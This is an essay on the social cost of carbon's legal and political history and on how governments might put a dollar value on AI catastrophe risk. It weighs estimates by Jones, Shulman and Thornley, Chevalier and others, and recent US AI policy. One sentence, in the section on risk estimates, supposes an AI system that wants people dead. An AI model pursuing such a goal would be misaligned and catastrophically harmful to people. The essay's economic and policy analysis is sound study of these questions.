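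The Eighth Circuit rejected Missouri's suit for the same reason in October 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it a year later. Both appeals courts decided only that opponents had to wait for a rule that relied on the $51 figure. Neither decided whether that value was lawful or reasonable, although the Harvard timeline describes the Eighth Circuit as upholding the estimates. When a rule does rely on a cost-benefit analysis, the Fifth Circuit noted, quoting an earlier case, "a serious flaw undermining that analysis can render the rule unreasonable."

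Clark's memorandum is hard to sue over for the same reason. It too is an instruction to agencies about analysis, and it regulates nobody outside the government. Opponents will generally have to challenge the rules that follow it.

### Nonacquiescence and the repeals of 2026

Clark wrote that neither his office nor EPA knew of any Supreme Court decision that requires agencies to quantify or price greenhouse gases. He told agencies to consult the Justice Department about their options under "the nonacquiescence doctrine" if an appeals court concludes that a statute requires this. His instruction not to price emissions applies even to agencies that count them because of appeals court rulings.

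*New White House Guidance Moves 'Social Cost of Carbon' Metric*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes nonacquiescence as treating unwelcome court decisions as nonbinding. In practice, the agency obeys the order in the case it lost but does not follow the court's reasoning in other cases. There is a respectable argument for doing this outside the appeals court's region, where its rulings do not bind and the agency may want another court to consider the question. Doing it within the region is much harder to defend. Clark did not say whether he meant nonacquiescence outside the region or within it.

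His advice also misses the main point of the fuel-economy ruling. The Ninth Circuit found that NHTSA had been inconsistent, because the agency set its standard by adding up benefits but omitted the most significant one. The court did not find that a statute required a carbon value. To support the finding of inconsistency, the judges cited the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which President Trump restored in 2025.

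Challenges to national rules under the Clean Air Act, such as the Natural Resources Defense Council's suit over the power-plant repeal, go to the appeals court in Washington. The Ninth Circuit's decision does not bind that court, though the judges there may find the reasoning persuasive. EPA is in a better position than NHTSA was in one respect, because it has counted the extra emissions from its vehicle repeal and the government has explained why it did not price them. But NHTSA could say in 2006 that no agency had an accepted value, whereas EPA had published its own only a little over two years before the repeal. EPA also priced fuel and vehicle technology decades into the future, so a challenger can accuse it of the same inconsistency as NHTSA.

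But a flawed analysis matters in court only if the agency relied on it. Under EPA's standard fuel assumptions, the vehicle repeal is a net loss even with no carbon value, so the agency can hardly defend the repeal mainly on its cost-benefit totals. If EPA argues that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to regulate these emissions, the judges may never consider the carbon value.

### States and countries that adopted EPA's values

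State and foreign governments can keep using a carbon value that the US federal government abandons. Sarinsky and Weatherford (2024), in *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, list governments that were using carbon values in May 2024. Minnesota required its utilities commission to use EPA's 2023 values for emissions from electricity generation. Canada adopted the same values in 2023, including for cost-benefit analysis of proposed regulations.

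New York used a social cost of greenhouse gases to credit nuclear plants for the emissions they avoid, Virginia required its regulator to use one when assessing new fossil-fuel plants, and Vermont used one for vehicle rules. Sarinsky and Weatherford do not specify whose figures these three states used. Germany had its own figures. The state imposed Minnesota's requirement, so the federal government's withdrawal does not by itself change it.

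Agreements between private parties and the government can also require a carbon value. In March 2023 a Utah coal company settled a lawsuit by agreeing to submit social cost estimates to BLM with any future plan to expand its mine.

### Fifty-three cost-benefit analyses

Court rulings show when an agency has to defend its carbon value, but not how often the value changes what agencies do. To test this, Hahn and Ritz (2015), in *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?*, searched for every economically significant federal rule that discussed the SCC between May 2008 and April 2013. They found 36 with enough information, from EPA and the departments of Energy and Transportation, containing 53 separate cost-benefit analyses. They compared the result of each analysis with and without the value of carbon, using the agency's own figures.

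| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Sign of net benefits in 53 analyses | 50 positive and 3 negative, with or without carbon |
| Sign of net benefits in 72 narrower categories | Changed in 2 |
| Carbon benefits as a share of net benefits | 14 percent on average, from −2 to 70 percent |
| Best option in 43 policies with 202 alternatives | Changed in 12 |
| Order of any two options in the same 43 policies | Changed in 20 |

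At the main 3 percent discount rate, counting the social cost of carbon did not change whether benefits exceeded costs in any of the analyses. The three analyses with net costs concerned limits on toxic pollution from boilers and power plants, which EPA seems to have adopted because the law required them. In the narrower categories, counting carbon reversed the result only for vending machines and commercial heating and cooling equipment. For one class of vending machine, it turned a loss of $3 million into a gain of $9 million.

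Even the three rules that agencies wrote specifically to fight climate change, all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, had net benefits without a carbon value. The fuel savings alone exceeded the costs. This result depends on counting fuel savings as a real gain to buyers, which some economists dispute. When Hahn and Ritz removed the savings, the carbon value determined whether benefits exceeded costs in one of seven vehicle analyses. It did so in all three of EPA's longer projections, which assumed that the standards would continue to 2050.

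Hahn and Ritz then examined the choice between stricter and looser versions of the same policy. Including carbon changed which version had the highest net benefits in 12 of 43 cases, or 28 percent. To estimate how often this affected the decision, they noted that agencies chose the top-ranked option 58 percent of the time. There were 4.7 options on average, so each lower-ranked one had about an 11 percent chance of being chosen. Reaching first place therefore raised an option's chance by 47 percentage points. Multiplying this by 28 percent suggests that carbon changed about 13 percent of decisions, or one in eight.

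The estimate of 13 percent is probably too high. In the 12 cases where counting carbon changed the top option, the agency chose the new one only six times. Hahn and Ritz assume that the SCC can affect a decision only by moving an option into first place. On that assumption, it changed at most six of the 43 decisions, or 14 percent. The 13 percent estimate is therefore right only if agencies would have decided differently in nearly all six cases without a carbon value, and they may have preferred some of those options anyway. Hahn and Ritz also searched the agencies' analyses for signs that carbon had been an important factor in the final choice, and found none.

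They suggest that agencies may have started with the easiest gains, policies that both cut emissions and save money. They doubt that the SCC was too small to matter, since it made up a noticeable share of net benefits. They also reject the idea that agencies propose major rules only if they pass a cost-benefit test, because earlier studies found many that fail.

### What the sample leaves out

The sample ends in April 2013, a month before the working group raised its central value by more than half. Most of the rules used about $20 a ton. A higher value would not have changed the main result, because a rule that passes with carbon valued at zero also passes at $190 a ton. But it could have changed the ranking of options more often, by making stricter standards look better.

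More than half of the policies were efficiency standards for products such as dishwashers and electric motors, which pay for themselves through lower energy bills. The ranking test depends even more on these standards, because all the Energy Department's rules gave enough information about rejected options, but only a third of those from EPA and the Transportation Department did. Hahn and Ritz also had to use the agencies' own estimates, and they suspect that with independent ones, the value placed on carbon would reverse the result more often.

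A study of published rules can't detect the ones that an agency dropped or never considered. Hahn and Ritz think this matters little, because laws and court decisions largely determine which rules agencies work on. That is plausible for efficiency standards, which the Energy Department must review by law, but less so for climate rules, where each administration has had much more freedom.

The carbon value mattered much more for several rules that agencies wrote or repealed after 2013. The benefits of BLM's methane rule exceeded its costs with the global value but not with the domestic one, because the gas it saved was worth less than the equipment. The same choice of value determined whether the Clean Power Plan's climate benefits alone covered its costs. With a carbon value of $190, every EPA scenario that shows a net gain from the 2026 vehicle repeal would show a net loss instead. The carbon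 value is most likely to be decisive when a rule's main purpose is to cut greenhouse gases and it has few other benefits.

### Does the number drive the decision?

The official figure has the most direct influence when an agency uses a formula to set a standard. NHTSA tightened its 2011 truck standard until marginal costs equaled marginal benefits, so a higher carbon value would have produced a stricter standard without anyone making a new decision. But few agencies are tied to such a formula. The Energy Department weighs seven factors under its statute, and it can reject an option with large net benefits if another factor outweighs them.

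In the methane case, BLM decided on the repeal before analyzing it. The judge noted that BLM had justified the repeal, without supporting analysis, before proposing it or asking for public comment. When environmental groups objected that the proposal lacked evidence, BLM made a spreadsheet to support its claim that the old rule would force small wells to close. The judge called this a "backwards approach to rulemaking." According to the case record, OIRA also recommended that BLM say it had never had the authority to issue the 2016 rule. BLM disagreed and offered different wording as a compromise.

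It is harder to show that the Obama administration worked backwards in the same way. The working group set one value for many rules, most of which would have passed without it. Hahn and Ritz suggest that the government may have adopted a carbon value because it gave the appearance of action on climate change, and that Congress may have tolerated it because it had little effect. They also mention that officials may simply have thought it right to count the damage.

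Later administrations worked hard to change the figure even though it appeared to have little effect, probably in large part because it matters more for some kinds of rule than for others. An administration that adopts efficiency standards can usually justify them by the energy they save, whatever a ton of carbon is worth. But one that repeals a methane rule has to explain why the country is better off with more methane in the air, and its cost-benefit case may depend on a low figure.

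## What an official valuation of AI catastrophe would contain

To value an AI catastrophe, a government would need to know how likely one is, how many people it would kill, and what dollar value to put on each death. US agencies already have such a value. In 2022 Congress asked for estimates of the likelihood and the number of deaths.

### What the US assessment quantified

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires the Department of Homeland Security to report every ten years on threats to civilization, including nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and emerging technologies. Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. The act requires such figures for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible," and it does not require a dollar value.

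The department commissioned the first assessment from RAND, a research organization. The summary of the resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), gives these likelihoods.

| Threat | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Asteroid that devastates the whole world | About once in 10 million years |
| Supervolcano eruption | About once in 15,000 years |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1 percent |
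| Nuclear war this century | Estimates from negligible to over 80 percent |
| AI catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" |

The summary gives no probability or dollar figure for an AI catastrophe, though it says a nuclear war could destroy hundreds of trillions of dollars in value. Willis and colleagues explain that AI risk is entirely new, so there is little evidence, and they would have low confidence even in a structured survey of experts. They also saw too little evidence that AI would lead to a global catastrophe in the period they studied.

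This is a reasonable position for AI, where there is no record of past catastrophes to count. But for nuclear war, RAND's analysts report the range of published estimates even though they call the true probability unknowable. They could have done the same for AI.

Economists who try to value AI risk start instead from the value of a statistical life.

### The formula

The simplest valuation multiplies three numbers and discounts the result:

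value = (reduction in probability × people at risk × value of a statistical life) / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate and t is the number of years until the catastrophe. The table applies the formula to a catastrophe that would kill everyone, counting 340 million Americans valued at $10 million each before discounting.

| Reduction in risk | Expected American deaths avoided | Value |
|---|---|---|
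| 1 percentage point | 3.4 million | $34 trillion |
| 0.01 point | 34,000 | $340 billion |
| 0.0001 point | 340 | $3.4 billion |

The first value is more than the United States produces in a year. If the catastrophe is ten years away, the $340 billion falls to about $279 billion at a 2 percent discount rate and $173 billion at 7 percent.

The formula avoids the unlimited losses of Weitzman's dismal theorem because it caps the loss at $10 million per American, or $3.4 quadrillion in total. It leaves out catastrophes that would kill only some people, for which we have to multiply by the share who would die. It also leaves out catastrophes that would kill nobody but permanently take away humans' control over their future, which the value of a statistical life cannot price. Finally, a rule that slows AI down could delay new medicines, and an agency would have to count the resulting deaths as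 a cost, at the same $10 million each.

An agency could publish a figure of $340 billion per 0.01 point of risk without new research. This would be the counterpart of the SCC's dollars per ton, but it would be much less useful because nobody can reliably connect it to a particular rule. Engineers can estimate how many tons of carbon dioxide a rule will avoid, but there is no comparable method for estimating how much mandatory security tests at AI companies, for example, would lower the risk.

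In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to develop a method for assessing AI risks, starting from a technique that engineers use for nuclear power plants. They think AI capabilities are growing faster than our ability to assess the risks reliably, and that current methods often depend on selective testing and undocumented assumptions.

### Jones's estimate

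*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person, which is about $85,000. If the risk is spread over two decades, this valuation could justify spending around 5 percent of GDP a year.

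This assumes that the money would remove the whole risk, so Jones also built a model in which it removes only part. His baseline case assumes a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a ten-year period, and gives no weight to future generations. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Optimal spending in the model is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

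| Change from the baseline | Recommended share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, letting the risk vary from 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

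The baseline result is inconsistent with the simple formula. Spending one year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and, on Jones's assumptions, lower each person's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000. Jones values removing all the removable risk at 60 percent of one year's GDP, yet the spending he recommends adds up to 158 percent of a year's GDP over the decade and removes only two-thirds of that risk.

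The cause seems to be a mix-up of units in this March 2025 draft. The model measures the value of a life in years of income but spending in ten-year periods. When both are in years, the first dollar spent in the baseline case brings back about 40 cents, so the best level of spending is zero. Correcting the units has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8 percent is therefore the corrected model's result for an extinction risk of 10 percent, and the 8.3 percent in the second row is its result for a risk of 5 percent.

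The abstract of the published chapter (Jones 2025) keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. That may still be right. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and at those levels the corrected model still implies very large spending.

The assumption about effectiveness matters even more. Jones had no data showing that it would take a year's GDP, about $29 trillion, to remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk. If it took only $29 billion, the country would get $8.5 trillion of benefit.

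Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* also finds that a low probability of catastrophe can justify very large spending on safety. In some of the cases it models, people would be better off not developing the technology at all.

### Shulman and Thornley's estimate

Longtermists, who put great weight on how humanity's distant future goes, argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley say they think democratic governments can't base policy on this argument, because many people reject its premise and anyone who accepts it could justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now, even if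 future generations don't matter at all.

In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 5 percent for nuclear war, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 10 percent for AI. Together these come to about 17 percent per century, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years.

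Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, so the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They assume the government pays every cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounted at 7 percent, the benefit is worth $646 billion, about 1.6 times the cost. Roughly 80 percent of it goes to Americans already alive.

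They consider a 0.5-point reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate more realistic. Under these assumptions, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The argument does not rely on longtermism. Even its cautious version assumes no concern for future people or foreigners. But its probabilities still come largely from Ord, himself a longtermist, and an official who distrusts his estimates would have to start again. The 0.5-point reduction is also more ambitious than it sounds, because it would remove over a quarter of the total risk in ten years.

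### Whether the money would reduce the risk

Shulman and Thornley support their 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk with a thought experiment. They ask us to imagine a huge number of worlds that differ in everything we are unsure about, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. The thought experiment clarifies their claim but doesn't provide evidence for it.

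There is some reason for doubt about AI policy in particular. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, questioned 24 US experts about 11 kinds of measure in three rounds in early 2025. The experts were not very optimistic about most of the measures, and grew more skeptical over the rounds that they were feasible. They favored voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks over mandatory audits and other strict rules. Romanosky and colleagues do not report how far any measure would lower the probability of a catastrophe, which is the number required for the formula.

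Some spending could even increase the risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Jones's paper, notes that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, points out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops. A model with a separate budget for safety therefore leaves out some of the effects of these proposals.

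Shulman and Thornley's ratio of 1.6 is also an average for the whole package. Suppose the first $100 billion brought $600 billion of the benefit and the other $300 billion brought only $46 billion. The package would still pass, although three-quarters of the money would be badly spent. They acknowledge diminishing returns elsewhere, in an example where either of two pandemic measures would lower the risk by 0.5 points alone, but the second would add only 0.25 points once the first is in place.

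The average ratio is an especially poor guide to the value of the AI work. Shulman and Thornley itemize about $320 billion in costs, of which up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance and most of the rest is for pandemics. The AI work could be the most cost-effective part of the package or achieve nothing, and the ratio would barely change.

### From small risks to extinction

Economists usually estimate the value of a statistical life from small changes in risk, often around 1 in 10,000. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size might not pay $100,000 to avoid one 100 times as large, because few people have that much to spend. The $340 billion figure is for a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, which is about the size of the changes economists have studied. The $34 trillion figure for a full point extrapolates from those small risks and probably overstates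 what Americans would pay.

The formula also treats extinction as the sum of separate deaths, an assumption that Lashkari questions. Extinction could be much worse than that sum, because it would also end every family, culture and project at once. But people might be willing to pay less to prevent it than the sum implies.

The economist Judith Chevalier (2025) tests the second possibility using asteroid defense in *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones. She estimates that US spending of about $3 billion cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones used a value of $7.5 million per life, after allowing for people being ten years older when the risk arrives.

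This is good evidence that Congress does not budget as the formula recommends, but weaker evidence that Americans place a low value on avoiding extinction. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9 percent thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense, and she suggests that the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge. She also assumes that doubling the spending would have doubled the gain in safety. If the early spending achieved most of the possible gain, $0.75 million is a lower limit on what Congress would have paid.

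Chevalier still agrees with Jones that society should be investing significantly in reducing AI risk.

### How far apart the risk estimates are

Ord's 10 percent estimate covers a century, and another researcher, Joseph Carlsmith, put the risk at more than 10 percent by 2070. They published these estimates in 2020 and 2021, before the recent rapid advances in AI. But Chevalier notes that some experts put the chance of extinction from AI as low as that of a serious asteroid strike. She puts the yearly chance of an asteroid causing a local disaster with mass casualties at 1 in 20,000, and of one that might end civilization at 1 in 700,000.

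The table shows what it would be worth to Americans, before discounting, to remove one-tenth of each risk.

| Chance of AI killing everyone within a decade | Basis | Value of removing a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | The lower survey median, if the whole risk fell within one decade | $17 trillion |
| 1 percent | Jones's baseline, and Ord's estimate spread over a century | $3.4 trillion |
| 0.05 percent | 1 in 20,000 a year | $170 billion |
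| 0.0014 percent | 1 in 700,000 a year | $4.9 billion |

The highest value is about 3,500 times the lowest. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions, since Ord counts any permanent loss of humanity's potential and the survey's questions went beyond deaths, but much of the gap is real disagreement.

The survey results are also sensitive to how the questions are framed. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that in an earlier survey of AI researchers, small changes in wording produced implausibly large changes in the answers. Lashkari quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main US association of AI researchers, objecting that many questions in the more recent survey take an "AI-doomer" perspective. The survey shows that many AI researchers take the risk seriously, but it is a poor basis for choosing between 1 and 5 percent.

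Detailed study of how AI might kill everyone has not closed the gap. A May 2025 RAND study, which The Sociable quotes, looked at nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. It found that none would plausibly cause extinction unless an actor was trying to, and that even then the actor would face serious obstacles. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist calls pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI. These are good reasons to doubt that extinction would happen by accident, but they are less reassuring about an AI system that wanted people dead. The study's conclusion also gives no probability that an agency could put into the formula.

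### The levers compared with those of the SCC

An official who wanted to change the valuation would have many of the same choices as with carbon, but their relative importance would be very different.

| Choice | Effect on the SCC | Effect on an AI valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate of 2 or 7 percent | About 120 times, for harm 100 years away | 1.6 times, for harm 10 years away |
| Harm to the world or only to Americans | 7 times, at a 3 percent discount rate | Up to 24 times |
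| Value of an American life | Matters mainly for the share of harm that comes from deaths | 2.4 times, across the Transportation Department's range |
| Probability of catastrophe | About 25 percent more for eight tipping points | About 3,500 times, across the estimates above |
| Effect of the policy | Agencies estimate the tons avoided | No agreed estimate |

The discount rate matters less because most of the people an AI catastrophe might kill in the next decade are alive now. It would matter more if the danger were further off or if the government counted future generations, as the SCC does. For a catastrophe 50 years away, lowering the rate from 7 to 2 percent would multiply the value by about 11.

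The world has about 24 times as many people as the United States, so counting every life at $10 million would make a global valuation about 24 times the domestic one. If the government instead scaled the value of a life to each country's income, as EPA did for the SCC, the global valuation would be only about four times the domestic one, because Americans earn roughly a quarter of the world's income.

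The arguments about scope are similar to those for carbon. A government that made AI safer would protect foreigners too, and Chevalier expects other countries to be tempted to free ride. Shulman and Thornley are more hopeful. On their cautious assumptions, a 0.1-point reduction in risk that cost $1 trillion would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

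The two inputs that matter most are the probability of catastrophe and the share of that risk a policy would remove, which are multiplied together. Suppose one official believes the risk is 5 percent and a rule would remove a tenth of it. The rule is then worth $17 trillion to Americans before discounting. If a second official believes the risk is 0.01 percent and the rule would remove a hundredth of it, the rule is worth $3.4 billion. The first value is 5,000 times the second, although both officials use the same population, discount rate and value of a life. EPA's $190 value for carbon is only 190 times the first Trump administration's lower value of $1.

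## Should AI risk policy rest on an official valuation? The argument from the carbon figures

Two officials could value the same AI rule at amounts thousands of times apart, so it is tempting to conclude that the government should not base AI policy on a valuation at all. The history of the SCC seems to support this. Nobody appears to have published the whole argument, so the version here is a reconstruction:

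1. The official SCC moved when the presidency changed party.
2. It moved mostly because of policy choices, not new evidence.
3. Rules that agencies had justified with the figure became unstable.
4. An official figure for AI catastrophe would be at least as easy to move.
5. Other bases for AI policy are steadier.

Therefore, policy on catastrophic AI risk should not rest on an official valuation.

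Several authors defend parts of this argument. Breakthrough Journal's *Climate Economists Need to Get Their House in Order* declines to endorse the SCC "as an input into policymaking." A student commentary from Temple Law describes it as a way of "translating political preferences into technical-looking numbers." The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most similar argument about AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, but their objection is that the estimates are unreliable, whereas the argument from carbon is that politicians would change them.

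Premises 1 to 4 show at most that a valuation is an unsteady basis for policy. The conclusion also needs premise 5, because an unsteady basis may still be the best one available.

### How far evidence moved the carbon figure

The record supports premise 1. At each change of party since 2017, the figure moved in the direction we would expect from the new president's climate policy. But three handovers are a small sample, and the figure also moved within presidencies, in 2013 and 2023.

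Four economists writing in *Science* (Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues, 2021) thought the 2017 cut had done little lasting harm. The Trump administration had changed the assumptions but never questioned the use of an SCC, and few economists accepted its changes. States including Illinois, Colorado and Washington had also built the federal figure into their energy policies. This view was reasonable in 2021, but in 2025 the second Trump administration did question the use of an SCC and told agencies to stop pricing emissions.

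For premise 2, we can compare the size of each move, using values for a ton emitted in 2020.

| Year | Change in the figure | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Up 1.6 times | Newer versions of the models |
| 2017 | Down 7 times, at a 3 percent discount rate | Counting only domestic harm |
| 2021 | Up 7 times | Counting global harm again |
| 2023 | Up 3.7 times | Lower discount rate (2.4 times) and everything else (1.6 times) |

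If we treat a doubling and a halving as moves of equal size, research and modeling account for about a sixth of the total movement in the social cost of carbon. The lower discount rate was also partly a response to evidence, because bond yields had fallen by 2023. If we count the whole change in the discount rate as a response to evidence, the share rises to a little under a third.

But the drop in 2017 and the recovery in 2021 cancel out. Adjusted for inflation, the global figure rose from about $32 in 2010 to $190 in 2023, and research and modeling account for about half of that rise on the same scale. Premise 2 is therefore right about the swings but only half right about the long-run trend.

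A supporter of premise 2 could reply that the models also contain value judgments. Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters show in *Normative aspects in modeling the urgency of climate policy* that choices about risk, time and inequality strongly affect the result. But these choices did not cause the swings of 2017 and 2021, when officials kept the same models.

### Whether rules fell because the figure fell

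The Congressional Research Service writes that the first Trump administration's lower estimates "played a role" in several decisions to repeal or revise rules. This claim is weaker than premise 3, which is true only if the figure made the rules less stable than they would have been without it.

There is good reason to doubt that the social cost of carbon (SCC) usually determined which rules were adopted. Agencies do not have to choose the rule with the largest net benefit, as the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University points out, and the benefits of federal rules typically far exceed their costs. Hahn and Ritz found that removing the carbon value never changed whether a rule's benefits exceeded its costs. The Obama administration expected the Clean Power Plan's local air-pollution benefits alone to exceed its costs, but the Trump administration repealed it. In 2026, EPA repealed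 its vehicle standards even though the agency's own standard assumptions showed a net loss from the repeal. A steadier SCC would not have saved either policy. In both cases, an election probably changed both the rule and the figure.

Premise 3 is more plausible for rules with few other benefits, such as the limits on methane from federal land, where switching to a domestic value turned a net benefit into a net cost. Some AI rules would be similar. For example, a requirement to test models for the ability to help make biological weapons would have few benefits besides a lower risk of catastrophe. But a requirement to protect AI models from theft would also prevent ordinary commercial losses, so an agency might be able to justify it without putting a value on catastrophe.

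### Would an AI figure be easier to move?

Premise 4 is the best supported of the five. Narayanan and Kapoor call forecasts of AI extinction risk "feelings dressed up as numbers," and they explain why evidence does so little to narrow the range of estimates. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid strike from thousands of small ones because they understand the physics that connects them. Forecasters of AI extinction have no comparable record or theory, so they rely on judgment.

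A forecaster's track record is not much help in deciding whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an answer below 1 percent. For the other to have a 95 percent chance of scoring better, each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or about a trillion under another.

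They also cite a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the median among people with strong records in general forecasting was 0.38 percent. An administration could therefore cut its valuation eightfold by consulting the second group instead of the first. That is slightly more than the sevenfold cut of 2017, and officials could defend either group as expert. (Both medians predate the last four years of progress in AI and may be a poor guide to what the same people would answer now.)

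The usual objection is that governments cannot avoid judging the probability. An official who rejects a costly safety rule because the risk is speculative acts as if the risk were small. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Applied strictly, this standard would also rule out many precautions against nuclear war, for which published probabilities differ just as widely. The objection is a good reason not to ignore the risk, but an official probability would still be just as easy to change.

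A more promising objection is that some official valuations are fairly steady. The value of a statistical life has risen with prices and incomes, but no new president has cut it sevenfold. Researchers can check it against the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. An AI valuation would multiply this number by a probability that nobody can check in the same way. Congress could limit agencies' discretion by requiring them to use the median answer of a particular panel, but somebody would still have to choose the panel.

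### US AI policy has swung without a valuation

US AI policy has changed direction at least twice since 2023, even though no US agency has based it on a dollar value for catastrophe. This suggests that official valuations are not the main cause of instability, because if they were, we would expect AI policy to have been steadier than climate policy.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report safety tests of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the same day he withdrew the carbon estimates, and soon signed another order intended to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Biden's licensing rules for exports of advanced chips and closed AI models remained in place at first, and Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* criticized the new administration for letting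 them take effect. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind those rules.

Policy then moved back toward control within the same presidency. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a voluntary program in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. By its terms, the order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

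Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable, until July 1. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing it widely. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the program "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same view in June. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, uses the phrase "de facto AI model licensing."

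This history shows that removing the valuation does not make policy steady. But it does not refute premise 5, because a supporter of the argument would not recommend presidential discretion as the alternative. The SCC and both AI programs depended on executive orders, which a president can revoke in a day. A better test of premise 5 is whether any alternative is harder to undo.

### Statutes and liability

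Statutes are harder to undo because Congress has to pass a new law to repeal one. They also give agencies powers that an executive order cannot create. Just Security, a legal publication, notes that the administration could impose mandatory licensing only under an existing statute or a new one.

Laws can still displace other laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state laws, but would let the federal government block unsafe models. Companies and states could not have relied on the state laws lasting, but they would at least have had months of public debate in which to object.

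A statute that leaves the main decision to an agency is less steady. EPA determined in 2009 that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger the public and repealed that finding in 2026, both without instructions from Congress. Congress could also make a valuation steadier by writing it into law. The Congressional Research Service notes that it could direct agencies to use particular carbon estimates, methods or discount rates. A dollar value in a statute would probably last longer than a safety threshold in an executive order, so a policy's legal form may affect how long it lasts more than whether it contains a valuation.

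The Senate draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies. Under a standard test for negligence, judges compare the cost of a precaution with the probability and size of the loss it would prevent. Courts would therefore make much the same calculation as an official valuation requires, but case by case and after a harm has happened.

Liability also works badly for the largest harms. At $10 million a life, an accident that killed 10 million people would cause $100 trillion in damage, more than three times what the United States produces in a year. No company could pay that, so liability for the full amount would deter a company little more than the prospect of bankruptcy already does. If everyone died, no one would be left to bring a lawsuit. Liability is more useful for smaller accidents that reveal careless practices before a catastrophe.

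### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

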